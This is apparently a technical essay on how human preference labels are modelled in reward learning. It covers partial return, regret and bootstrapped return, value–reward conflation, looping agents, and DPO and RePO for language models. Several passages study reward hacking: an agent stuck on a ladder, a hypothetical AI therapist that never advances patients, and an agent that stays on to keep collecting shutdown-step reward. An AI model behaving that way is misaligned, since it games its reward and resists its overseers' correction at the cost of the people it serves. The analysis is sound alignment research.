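It is less clear whether the results apply when people haven't learned the rewards as a list of prices. Someone judging how politely a robot behaves, for example, has no numbers to add up. The researchers point out that the question can be changed without knowing the reward function, and that people can be trained on a different task. But even in the spaceship experiment, they taught everyone the new prices before the test. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule to new prices, but it didn't test whether they can apply it to goals they have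 never expressed as numbers.

### Whether steering changes what people want

The researchers argue that their methods change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. The design of the experiments almost guaranteed this, because the goal was to earn points for an imaginary van and nobody had a personal stake in the outcome. The results therefore can't show whether similar training would change the goals of someone judging a robot in their own kitchen.

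Surveys from the first training experiment give some evidence that people can apply a rule without adopting it as their own view. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. The ratings also suggest that people trained on partial return fairly often have to answer against their own judgement to follow the rule.

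Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often construct preferences on the spot from the context rather than express stable ones, especially when judging values. They asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, although the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. If people have no settled view, asking the question partly creates the preference it is supposed to measure.

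Two pairs of prompts can't show how common this is, and people comparing delivery routes can work out an answer from the prices. But the objection matters for the less clear-cut judgements that designers most want to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that feedback reflects the interface as well as the person. On that view, even the unchanged question, "Which path do you prefer?", affects how people answer.

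Dandekar and colleagues suggest influencing raters in a different way, by bringing their beliefs about an agent closer to what it can do. This seems easier to defend than teaching raters a scoring rule, provided the information they are given is accurate, because it corrects a mistake they would presumably want to avoid.

### Asking for both outcomes and decisions

A designer can steer people towards different models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting a separate dataset under each model and learning from the datasets together. In their example, preferences based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and preferences based on regret show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

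In the earlier lottery example, a ticket has a 1% chance of winning, and the true rewards are 98 for a win and −2 for a loss. A dataset of regret-based choices couldn't rule out a flat reward of −1 for buying a ticket, but a dataset of partial-return choices could, because people who judge by partial return prefer a win to not buying. A learner could fit one reward function to both datasets by scoring each set of labels with its own preference model and adding the losses.

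Even together, the datasets may not be enough to answer important questions. Suppose the partial-return answers are noiseless, so they show only that a win beats not buying and not buying beats a loss. Rewards of 8.9 for a win and −1.1 for a loss also fit those answers. These rewards average −1 per ticket, so they fit the regret-based answers too. If the chance of winning rises to 5%, a ticket earns 3 points on average under the true rewards but loses 0.6 under the alternative rewards. The learner could infer that winning is good but not whether the better odds justify buying a ticket.

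The proposal also depends on getting people to follow two different models reliably. The researchers leave this for future work, and their experiments with question wording suggest that wording alone may not be enough.

### Choosing which clips to show

A designer can reduce the need to influence how people choose by showing clips for which the models predict the same preferences, such as the complete runs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used in their work on repairing reward functions. They suspect that using complete runs made their results noisier, because the learner had to work out which steps of each long run were good.

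Using short clips with the same starting state made the training simpler, because raters who judge by regret did not have to consider how good that state was. However, if people judge by bootstrapped return, these comparisons cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping.

A designer who wants to use partial return but can't stop raters from looking ahead can show them pairs of clips that end in the same state. The reward that raters expect afterward is then the same for both clips and doesn't affect their choice, but such pairs are rare outside small grids.

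If the task can end at different times, a designer who uses partial return should also include clips that end early, in both success and failure, rather than leave this to random sampling.

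## What happens when the wrong model is assumed

Even with careful questions and well-chosen clips, people may not judge the way a learner assumes. In the most common mismatch, the learner assumes partial return but raters look beyond the end of the clip. Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that this error is often mild when raters judge by regret. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that it can lead to the worst possible behaviour when raters judge by bootstrapped return.

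### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Partial return is the sum of the rewards in a clip, and negated regret is the sum of the optimal advantages. A learner that assumes partial return looks for numbers whose sums explain people's choices, and treats those numbers as the reward. If people judge by regret, it finds the optimal advantages, A*. In the corridor, the learner finds 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left, and an agent then trains to maximize these values as if they were rewards.

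Knox and colleagues prove that the agent still has the same optimal policies. The proof uses only the fact that the highest value of A* in every state is 0:

1. No reward is above 0, so no policy can have a return above 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such actions has a return of 0, so the best possible return from every state is 0.
3. An action's Q-value is its reward plus the best return available afterwards. The second part is 0, so the Q-value equals the immediate reward.
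4. The optimal actions are therefore those with a reward of 0. These are also the actions with an advantage of 0 under the true reward, so they are the actions that were optimal all along.

The discount factor doesn't matter here because it only multiplies zeros. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead either. It can act greedily, taking whichever action has the highest learned number in the current state.

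Reinforcement learning on A* is therefore unnecessary, but it is easy. In 100 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. The agents learned fastest from the exact A*, more slowly from an estimate based on 100,000 noiseless labels, and slowest from the true reward. The researchers suggest that this may explain why algorithms based on partial return work well even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly.

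The proof covers only the environment in which people made their choices, as the example of the new opening at cell 0 showed.

### Loops that pay

In practice, a learner only estimates A*, so its highest estimate in a state may be slightly above or below 0. This offset doesn't affect a greedy agent's choices, because adding the same amount to every action in a state doesn't change which one is best, but it can affect the choices of an agent that adds up rewards over time.

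Suppose the learner's numbers for the corridor are all too high by 1.5. Labels on clips of equal length can't rule out this error. A step right is then worth 1.5 and a step left −0.5. The greedy agent still walks right, but an agent that maximises its total can gain 1 point by stepping right and back again, and can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. If the numbers were too high by only 0.5, the same two steps would lose 1 point and the agent would head for the goal.

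Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. Without discounting, an agent avoids ending the run if any loop has a positive total reward, since it can accumulate unlimited reward by repeating that loop. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent ends the run, because continuing forever would accumulate unlimited negative reward. Ending the run is harmful in tasks where the agent should keep going.

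The researchers tested this prediction on 90 grid worlds of at most ten cells. Ending the episode was best in 60, and continuing forever was best in the other 30. They learned from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated regret-based labels, using clips of one or two steps, with or without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent that acted greedily on the learned numbers with one that treated them as rewards. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

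The mistake therefore made no difference in 93% of runs, although the worlds were very small. Knox and colleagues don't know what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative in a particular case, and they warn designers not to rely on it.

A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the run has ended, with a reward of 0 for every step after the end. In the corridor, suppose one clip enters the goal on its first move and stays there, while another takes two steps right without reaching it. Both have zero regret, so people choose each half the time. If the learner's numbers are too high by c, it scores the clips c and 2c, which are equal only if c is 0. In 30 larger grid worlds, adding such clips greatly improved agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards. It also moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, especially with more labels, but did not bring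 it to 0.

Another remedy is to subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers in that state. This removed every difference between the two kinds of agent in the 90 tiny worlds. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because it is safe only if people judge by regret. Suppose people judge by partial return and the learner correctly finds a reward of −1 for every move in the corridor. The subtraction would turn every reward into 0, and the agent would have no reason to go anywhere.

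In the published version of their paper, Knox and colleagues describe performance with the added clips as "worse but not catastrophically so". They also warn against simply trusting partial return, because an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task often remains.

### Stuck one step from the goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

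- In the common state, the reward is 0. "Move" takes the agent to the stepping stone with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the stepping stone, which the paper calls the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. "Move" takes the agent to the goal, and "stay" keeps it at the stepping stone.
- At the goal, the reward is M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01, so the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step.

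Now suppose the learned reward is correct except at the stepping stone, where it is 1 instead of −1. The cycle appears to earn 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the stepping stone appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

Any learned reward above about 0.2 at the stepping stone would trap the agent. This threshold is so low because the wait is long. If the agent waited only 15 steps on average, the learned reward would have to exceed 1.25 to trap the agent, so a value of 1 would do no harm.

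A learner could easily make this mistake, because the stepping stone is a very good place to be. With V* set to 0 in the common state, it is 18.6 at the stepping stone and 19.8 at the goal. The paper measures the error by a degree of conflation β, which is the share of value mixed into the learned reward:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × V*

Scaling the learned reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change β. A β of about 0.1 gives the stepping stone its reward of 1, and a β of just over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up earning −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

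The other two theorems show how the usual way of learning rewards produces conflation. In their setting, raters compare single steps from the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return with perfectly accurate values. The learner assumes that raters judge by partial return and that reward depends only on the state, and it counts the reward of the state the agent reaches. Because both steps begin in the same state, the raters' choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached, which the learner treats as a difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

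In the example, staying at the stepping stone then appears to earn 18.6 per step. With ε at 0.01, the agent gets stuck for any M above 1.01, which includes nearly every goal worth the 1 point lost in reaching it. More labels or better-informed raters wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes unlimited labels and correct values. The paper predicts, without proof, that longer clips will produce a mixture of reward and value that is still severely misaligned.

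The second theorem, that the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, holds in any environment where people compare steps this way. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that the agent gets stuck for only one environment, the three-state example. It suggests that similar trouble is likely wherever agents can't often revisit states with high reward but can easily return to states with high value and low reward. The paper's real example comes from Atari experiments that Borja Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy and the paper both attribute this to conflation. That explanation is plausible, but the agent's behavior doesn't prove that raters were looking ahead, since a reward network can also move credit to earlier steps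 when the labels reflect only reward.

The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward function gives reward for each short success and cured patients stop coming, the therapist gets the most reward by never moving on to longer periods. Similarly, if people want to shut down an agent that gets reward for each step towards shutting down, it might stay on to keep taking those steps.

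### Why one mistake is mild and the other severe

Comparing the reward the agent gets by going in circles or standing still shows that the two results are consistent. The table shows the average reward per step in the three-state example, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| What the agent treats as reward | Going round the full cycle | Staying at the stepping stone |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
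| True reward, but 1 at the stepping stone | 0.21 | 1 |
| V* | 0.38 | 18.6 |
| A* | 0 | −1.19 |

A* includes the value of the next state but subtracts the value of the current one. An agent that stays put gains and loses the same value, so waiting at a valuable state earns nothing extra. When V* is the reward, nothing is subtracted, so the agent collects the same 18.6 points at every step while it stays there.

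The same is true of longer loops. In the corridor, stepping right and then left earns 0 − 2 = −2 under A*, the same total as under the true reward. The values cancel because the loop ends where it began. This is why potential shaping is harmless to an agent in an unchanged environment.

The baseline can be any policy, not just the best one. Marklund and Van Roy prove that any policy's advantages, used as rewards, rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. Suppose raters judge each move in the corridor against an agent that needs two moves to advance one cell. A step right, towards the goal, then has an advantage of +1, and a step left has an advantage of −3. Although each step towards the goal earns a positive reward, stepping right and back loses 2 points, so an agent trained on these rewards gains nothing by moving back and forth.

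Adding an incorrect constant to the reward can also make looping worthwhile, as in the experiments by Knox and colleagues, but the right constant would fix that. In the three-state example, every run lasts forever, so a constant adds the same amount to every policy's average reward and can't make the agent leave the stepping stone.

Designers who write rewards by hand face a similar choice. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent on visual tasks with several subgoals. They compared rewarding each change in progress with rewarding all progress so far at every step. Rewarding changes led to complete success 3.2 percentage points more often on a set of 500 tasks. The modest gap makes sense because each task had a limited number of actions, so the agent could not keep collecting rewards forever.

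Human raters seem to fall between the two cases. In the delivery task, people counted nearly all of the last state's value but subtracted only about half of the first state's, which left 0.41 of the value in the score. If a learner spread this evenly as reward over the three steps of a clip, the degree of conflation would be about 0.12, twice what it takes to trap the agent in the three-state example. This is a rough extrapolation from one small grid, but it means we shouldn't assume the milder result applies to people.

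### The data and the form of the reward

The form of the learned reward can matter as much as how people judge clips. The table shows what a learner that assumes partial return infers from unlimited labels for one-step clips. The results assume deterministic transitions, well-informed raters, and a true reward that depends only on the state.

| Raters judge by | The two clips start in | Learned reward can depend on | Result |
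|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Any states | State and action | A* plus a constant |
| Bootstrapped return | Any states | State and action | Q* plus a constant |
| Either | The same state | Only the state reached | V* plus a constant |
| Either | The same state | State and action | Q* plus any amount for each starting state |

Q* is the reward for a step plus the value of the next state, so using Q* as the reward function rewards the agent for value at every step, much as using V* does.

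When both clips start in the same state, raters who judge by regret and raters who judge by bootstrapped return give identical answers, so regret-based choices can also produce the severe case if the learned reward depends only on the state reached. If the reward can also depend on the action, both A* and Q* fit the labels perfectly, and which one the learner ends up with depends on details such as how its network is initialized.

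A more restricted reward function can prevent this problem. In the delivery task, for example, the learner fit weights for only six features, so it could not reward the van for being near the destination. This may partly explain why the partial return model produced good policies from people's choices in that task, even though it described those choices less well than the regret model did.

### Each model against the others

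Marklund and Van Roy ask whether learning with each of the three models recovers an aligned reward when raters judge by one of the other two. Their answers assume unlimited labels. In the middle row, the learner knows the true transition probabilities, but the raters may not.

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
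| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs / false beliefs | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

**People judge by partial return.** A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can match these choices by setting all its value estimates to 0. A learner that assumes regret has no such option. Marklund and Van Roy show this with two states, one good and one bad. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. The rewards are as follows, with ε now standing for a small cost:

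| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −ε | 0 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 |

If ε is 0.1, the best policy is to stay in the good state, which loses 0.1 per step. Moving back and forth loses 0.5 per step on average. People who judge one-step clips by partial return ignore what comes next, so they slightly prefer leaving the good state to staying there. A learner that assumes regret will infer from this preference that leaving is the better decision.

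That conclusion follows when both clips start in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy instead sample from all one-step clips, which makes the failure slightly different from the one they describe. People prefer both actions in the good state to any action in the bad one, which pushes both advantages up to their maximum of 0. With ε at 0.1, the best fit gives leaving the good state the same advantage as staying, so the "no" in the table is still correct.

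If people judge by regret and their beliefs are correct, all three learners find a reward that works in the current environment. For example, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return can use A* as the reward and set its value estimates to 0.

All three learners fail if the people giving preferences have false beliefs. Suppose a viewer of the corridor thinks that stepping left from cell 1 takes the agent through a hidden passage to the goal. She then believes that stepping left from cells 1 and 2 and stepping right from cell 0 are all optimal, with an advantage of 0, and that stepping right from cell 2 has an advantage of −1. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards will walk left from cell 2 and then move between cells 0 and 1 forever, because each of these steps has a reward of 0. Bootstrapped return does not prevent this, because the viewer's false beliefs affect her judgement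 of every step, not only the value of the last state.

When people judge by bootstrapped return, a learner that assumes partial return can't match their choices exactly, so what it learns depends on which pairs they see. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and action b a reward of 0.5, and each can lead to a state that the person values at 1 or at −1. If a leads to the better state and b to the worse one, their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, and people pick a 82% of the time. If the outcomes are swapped, they pick a only 8% of the time. If the data contains only these two kinds of pair, the learner ranks a above b when the first kind makes up more than about 57% of it. A designer could therefore reverse the learned ranking by changing the mix of pairs people see.

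A learner that assumes people judge by regret also fails in this row. People who expect nothing to follow the trajectory judge by partial return, so the two-state example applies to them.

### The safest assumption when nobody knows

In the table, assuming bootstrapped return succeeds whenever either of the other assumptions does, and in one case where both fail. It also doesn't require the learner to know how the environment works, which may be a significant advantage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In other work, they show that none of the three standard behavioural models in inverse reinforcement learning is robust to even slight errors about transition probabilities or discounting. Both results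 concern demonstrations, so they don't carry over directly to choices between clips. But a learner that assumes regret also has to calculate values from transition probabilities, which is reason to suspect a similar weakness.

I would choose bootstrapped return if labels were plentiful, but the table makes it look safer than it is. The "yes" entries hold only with unlimited labels, and fitting a second function takes more data. Marklund and Van Roy's grid experiment used only raters who followed the model, so it doesn't show how the learner performs under a mismatch when labels are limited.

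The choice of clips also affects whether a learner can tell reward from value. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can't do so with one-step clips, deterministic transitions and a reward that depends on the action. In the corridor, it can fit the labels equally well with a reward of −1 per move and correct values, or with Q* as the reward and values of zero. The second fit mistakes Q* for the reward, as a learner assuming partial return would. Longer clips can separate reward from value, especially when both clips in a pair end in the same state.

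If labels are too scarce for this, partial return may still be a reasonable choice, particularly with a restricted reward and clips that continue after the run ends. The designer should check whether the trained agent stays somewhere useful without finishing the task. Watching the agent may reveal this behavior, as it did with the agent on the ladder, but only after the agent has learned it.

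## What the models imply for language models trained on preferences

Chatbot developers usually assume partial return too. Knox and colleagues list ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 among the systems tuned under this assumption. Raters pick the better of two possible replies in a conversation. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. However, these scores don't have to be interpreted as rewards.

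### One prompt and two replies

When language models are trained on preferences, the conversation so far is the state and a whole reply is a single action. Each segment in a pair is therefore one action from the same state, so regret and bootstrapped return with correct expectations predict the same choices, though partial return can still predict different choices.

We can't tell from the labels alone which of these models is right. Suppose a set of scores fits the labels. Subtracting each prompt's highest score from all of that prompt's scores gives the best reply a score of 0 and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. As the previous section showed, a reward function whose maximum is 0 in every state is its own optimal advantage function. The same labels could therefore come from people who judge by immediate reward or from people who judge by regret.

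Training then treats each reply as a separate task that ends when the reply does, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues object that developers don't explain this choice, even though chatbots hold long conversations and rewards are supposed to add up over a task. The choice is also arbitrary under partial return, because the discount factor can't be inferred from single-action labels.

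Knox and colleagues suggest reading the learned numbers as optimal advantages instead. An advantage already includes a reply's later consequences, so a model that picks the reply with the highest number acts optimally over the whole conversation. The discount factor no longer matters, and developers can keep running the same code.

### Guessing or asking

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the football championship, and is equally likely to mean either of two sports. A right answer scores 4 points, a wrong one scores 0, and any answer ends the conversation. Asking a clarifying question loses 1 point because it tries the user's patience, but the user always replies, and the chatbot then knows the right answer. Guessing scores 2 points on average, while asking first scores 3.

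| Situation and reply | Immediate reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question: guess | 2 | −1 |
| Ambiguous question: ask | −1 | 0 |
| After the user clarifies: answer | 4 | 0 |
| After the user clarifies: ask again | −1 | −1 |

Raters who judge by immediate reward prefer the guess to the question 95% of the time, while raters who judge by regret prefer the question 73% of the time. A chatbot that treats each reply separately will therefore learn to guess if it is trained on the first group's preferences, and to ask if it is trained on the second group's.

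Adding up the numbers over the conversation removes this difference. Guessing totals 2 points in the reward column and −1 in the advantage column, while asking once and then answering totals 3 and 0, so the chatbot should ask whichever column is used.

But adding up the scores carries the same risk as in the corridor, because the labels leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. If all the learned numbers are too high by 1.5, a needless question scores 0.5 in both columns, and a chatbot that maximises its total can keep asking questions forever. Treating each reply separately avoids this. The usual training method is therefore justified if the learned numbers are read as advantages, but looks like a mistake if they are read as rewards.

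### Turns and tokens

A language model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each turn of a conversation contains its own sequence of decisions. Knox and colleagues note that people often confuse this sequence with the sequence of turns. Choosing tokens is a way of searching an enormous set of possible replies, and the user doesn't respond until the reply is complete. In a common method, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the reward model's score for the whole reply. That score can be an immediate reward or an advantage in the conversation, and the method works the same way with either.

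### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. It assumes that training should earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the language model as it was before preference training. The best policy for this goal is

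π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO therefore uses β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as a reply's score and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss.

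Suppose the reference chatbot guesses 80% of the time and asks a question 20%, and β is 1. If raters judge by regret, the question's score must be 1 higher than the guess's. This multiplies the odds of asking by e, raising them from 0.25 to 0.68, so the trained chatbot asks 40% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it would ask almost every time. If raters judge by immediate reward and β is 1, it asks only 1% of the time.

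The derivation also works with Q* in place of the reward. The term β log Z(x) is then V*, and DPO's score is Q* − V*, the optimal advantage. Both values include the penalty for departing from the reference. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of Contrastive Preference Learning in which each segment is one action and both segments start in the same state.

Summed reward and regret also predict the same choices when each token is treated as an action, as in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). This is because adding a token is deterministic, and both replies start from the same prompt and run to the end. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward function, and that it always learns the optimal advantages for some reward function.

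They also tested whether DPO identifies which tokens matter when people judge only whole replies. In one example, they inserted a false salary and a false job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The trained model gave the false details low scores and scored the other tokens about the same as before. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger tests.

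### RePO and unfinished reasoning

The readings differ when people judge unfinished replies. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for regret. If only the final answer to a maths problem earns a reward, every unfinished solution has a partial return of 0, so a promising first step scores the same as a hopeless one. People would usually prefer the promising step because they imagine how the solution will continue, but they may prefer the other step if they expect the writer to go wrong later.

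The researchers make a similar point about a popular automatic method that labels a reasoning step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. Developers often treat these labels as rewards, but the labels measure the step's value.

Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), adapts the regret from Policy-labeled Preference Learning to language models. For text q and next step o, the negated regret is

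α log[π*(o|q)/π_ref(o|q)] − α D

The first term is DPO's score with α in place of β. D measures how far the policy that wrote the reply, μ, is expected to depart from the optimal policy in the rest of the reply. Like Policy-labeled Preference Learning, RePO estimates D from the recorded steps that follow:

score of a reply = α Σ { log[π(o)/π_ref(o)] + average of log[π(o′)/μ(o′)] over all later steps o′ }

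The sum runs over the steps of the reply, and the loss is again the cross-entropy of the score difference. When μ is unknown, a variant called RePO_det treats the recorded text as certain, as the earlier method did.

This score gives more weight to the end of a reply, because each step is included in the averages for all the steps before it. In a reply of 100 tokens, the last token's log-probability counts about six times as much as the first's. Maths solutions usually end with the answer, so the extra weight could help even if regret doesn't explain the preferences.

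The researchers trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. For general chat, GPT-5-mini rated four replies to each of 16,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the top reply with one of the others. For maths, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which learns from replies marked individually as good or bad. The first three rows show win rates according to AI judges, and the remaining rows show the percentage of problems solved.

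| Test | Parameters | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
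| MATH (competition maths) | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, but KTO, which doesn't model regret, beats RePO in four of the seven. When the researchers repeated the maths tests with five random seeds, KTO had the higher average on both GSM8K and MATH at both sizes, although one of the gaps was only 0.1 points. They had tuned only RePO's settings for maths, and its learning rate was ten times that of the other methods. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RePO_det raised the MATH score from 42.2% to 46.5% but slightly lowered the GSM8K score. DPO lowered the MATH score to 34.6%.

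These comparisons don't test the argument about unfinished reasoning, because the labels covered complete replies and came from programs. In a further experiment, however, the researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs with the full version marked as preferred. With the smaller model, the extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed near 80%. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO already has a bias towards finished solutions, which DPO has to learn from data.

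However, DPO had scored 77.3% without the extra pairs in the main experiment, so much of its improvement could be variation between runs. Partial return also predicts a preference for finished solutions, since only the finished solution has earned the reward. Under Knox and colleagues' definition of regret, the finished and unfinished versions tie because neither contains a mistake. RePO's regret favours the finished version because the writer of the unfinished one might still make a mistake.

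### Looking further into the conversation

Raters can take later turns of a conversation into account more reliably if they see those turns. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because raters see only the next reply, which makes a complete but presumptuous answer look better than a question.

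The researchers tested an alternative on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. A language model played users who wanted different answers, replied to each clarifying question, and received a final answer. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions by the share of users who got the right answer, then trained on these rankings with DPO. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the answers matched what users wanted, from 0 to 100.

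| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ranked by single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by final answers worked best for all three models, while ranking by single replies made Llama 3 slightly worse. Part of the advantage may arise because the final-answer rankings used the known right answers, which the existing reward model did not have. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real raters judge clarifying questions.

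In effect, Zhang and colleagues estimate the Q-value of each question under the model that will give the final answer. This estimate is close to SP3O's score.

Averaging over users also removes the effect of luck. Suppose the chatbot's guess about the football championship is right 60% of the time. A correct guess earns 4 points and a wrong one earns 0, so guessing averages 2.4 points, still less than the 3 points from asking. But a rater who compares complete conversations and always picks the one with the higher total will prefer a correct guess to asking. Guessing wins 60% of these comparisons, so DPO would teach the chatbot to guess. Raters who judge by regret would prefer asking whether or not the guess was correct.

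Other recent methods for conversations use a range of scores:

- **Immediate reward.** In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), automatic scores for content, sound and style rank several replies to the same history, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Later turns don't affect the ranking.
- **Weighted partial return.** *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) gives each turn a reward for how well the chatbot has inferred the user's preferences, then uses a weighted sum as the reward for the conversation. It trains on these totals without pairwise choices.
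- **Expected continuation.** In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), a chatbot and a simulated user continue the conversation for several turns after each candidate reply, and an evaluator scores the resulting branches. The score therefore depends on how the current chatbot carries on, as in SP3O.

*Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) notes that judging an intermediate turn by looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because it requires sampling several replies and simulating the whole conversation for each. It also criticises most multi-turn methods for treating every turn equally. Its own method compares each reply with what the user expects. Regret also compares a reply with a standard, but that standard is the best possible reply, which may be far from what the user expects.

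The same choice arises for AI agents that browse the web or write code. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete agent trajectories, with people judging only the final output, could teach an agent how to explore. But their proof assumes deterministic transitions, and websites and other people don't respond predictably. If a coding agent runs a risky command without a backup and nothing goes wrong, someone judging by regret has reason to mark it down, but someone judging by outcomes doesn't.

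### When the choice changes the trained model

The debate seems to make little difference to how developers train chatbots today. If raters compare replies to the same prompt and training treats each reply separately, the labels, loss and trained model seem to be the same under both readings. Knox and colleagues likewise describe their proposal as a new interpretation of the same algorithm. What raters take into account still matters a great deal, as the chatbot that learned to guess or ask shows. Telling raters to consider the rest of the conversation could therefore change a chatbot more than reinterpreting its reward model would.

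The choice of model starts to matter when developers collect other kinds of comparisons, such as comparisons of unfinished solutions or of excerpts from different conversations. It also matters when they add up the learned numbers over several turns, or when users begin to behave differently. Suppose users start leaving instead of answering clarifying questions. Asking now earns −1 and guessing still earns 2, but the advantages learned earlier are still higher for asking. A chatbot with the correct reward function could work out that it should guess.

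Knox and colleagues see this kind of adaptation as a reason to learn a reward function that works over whole conversations. If people judge by regret, learning that reward function requires recomputing optimal advantages throughout training, which they describe as a research challenge for tasks as complex as language. Contrastive Preference Learning avoids this recomputation, and Hejna and colleagues proposed applying it to multi-turn dialogue. In 2023, they knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models.
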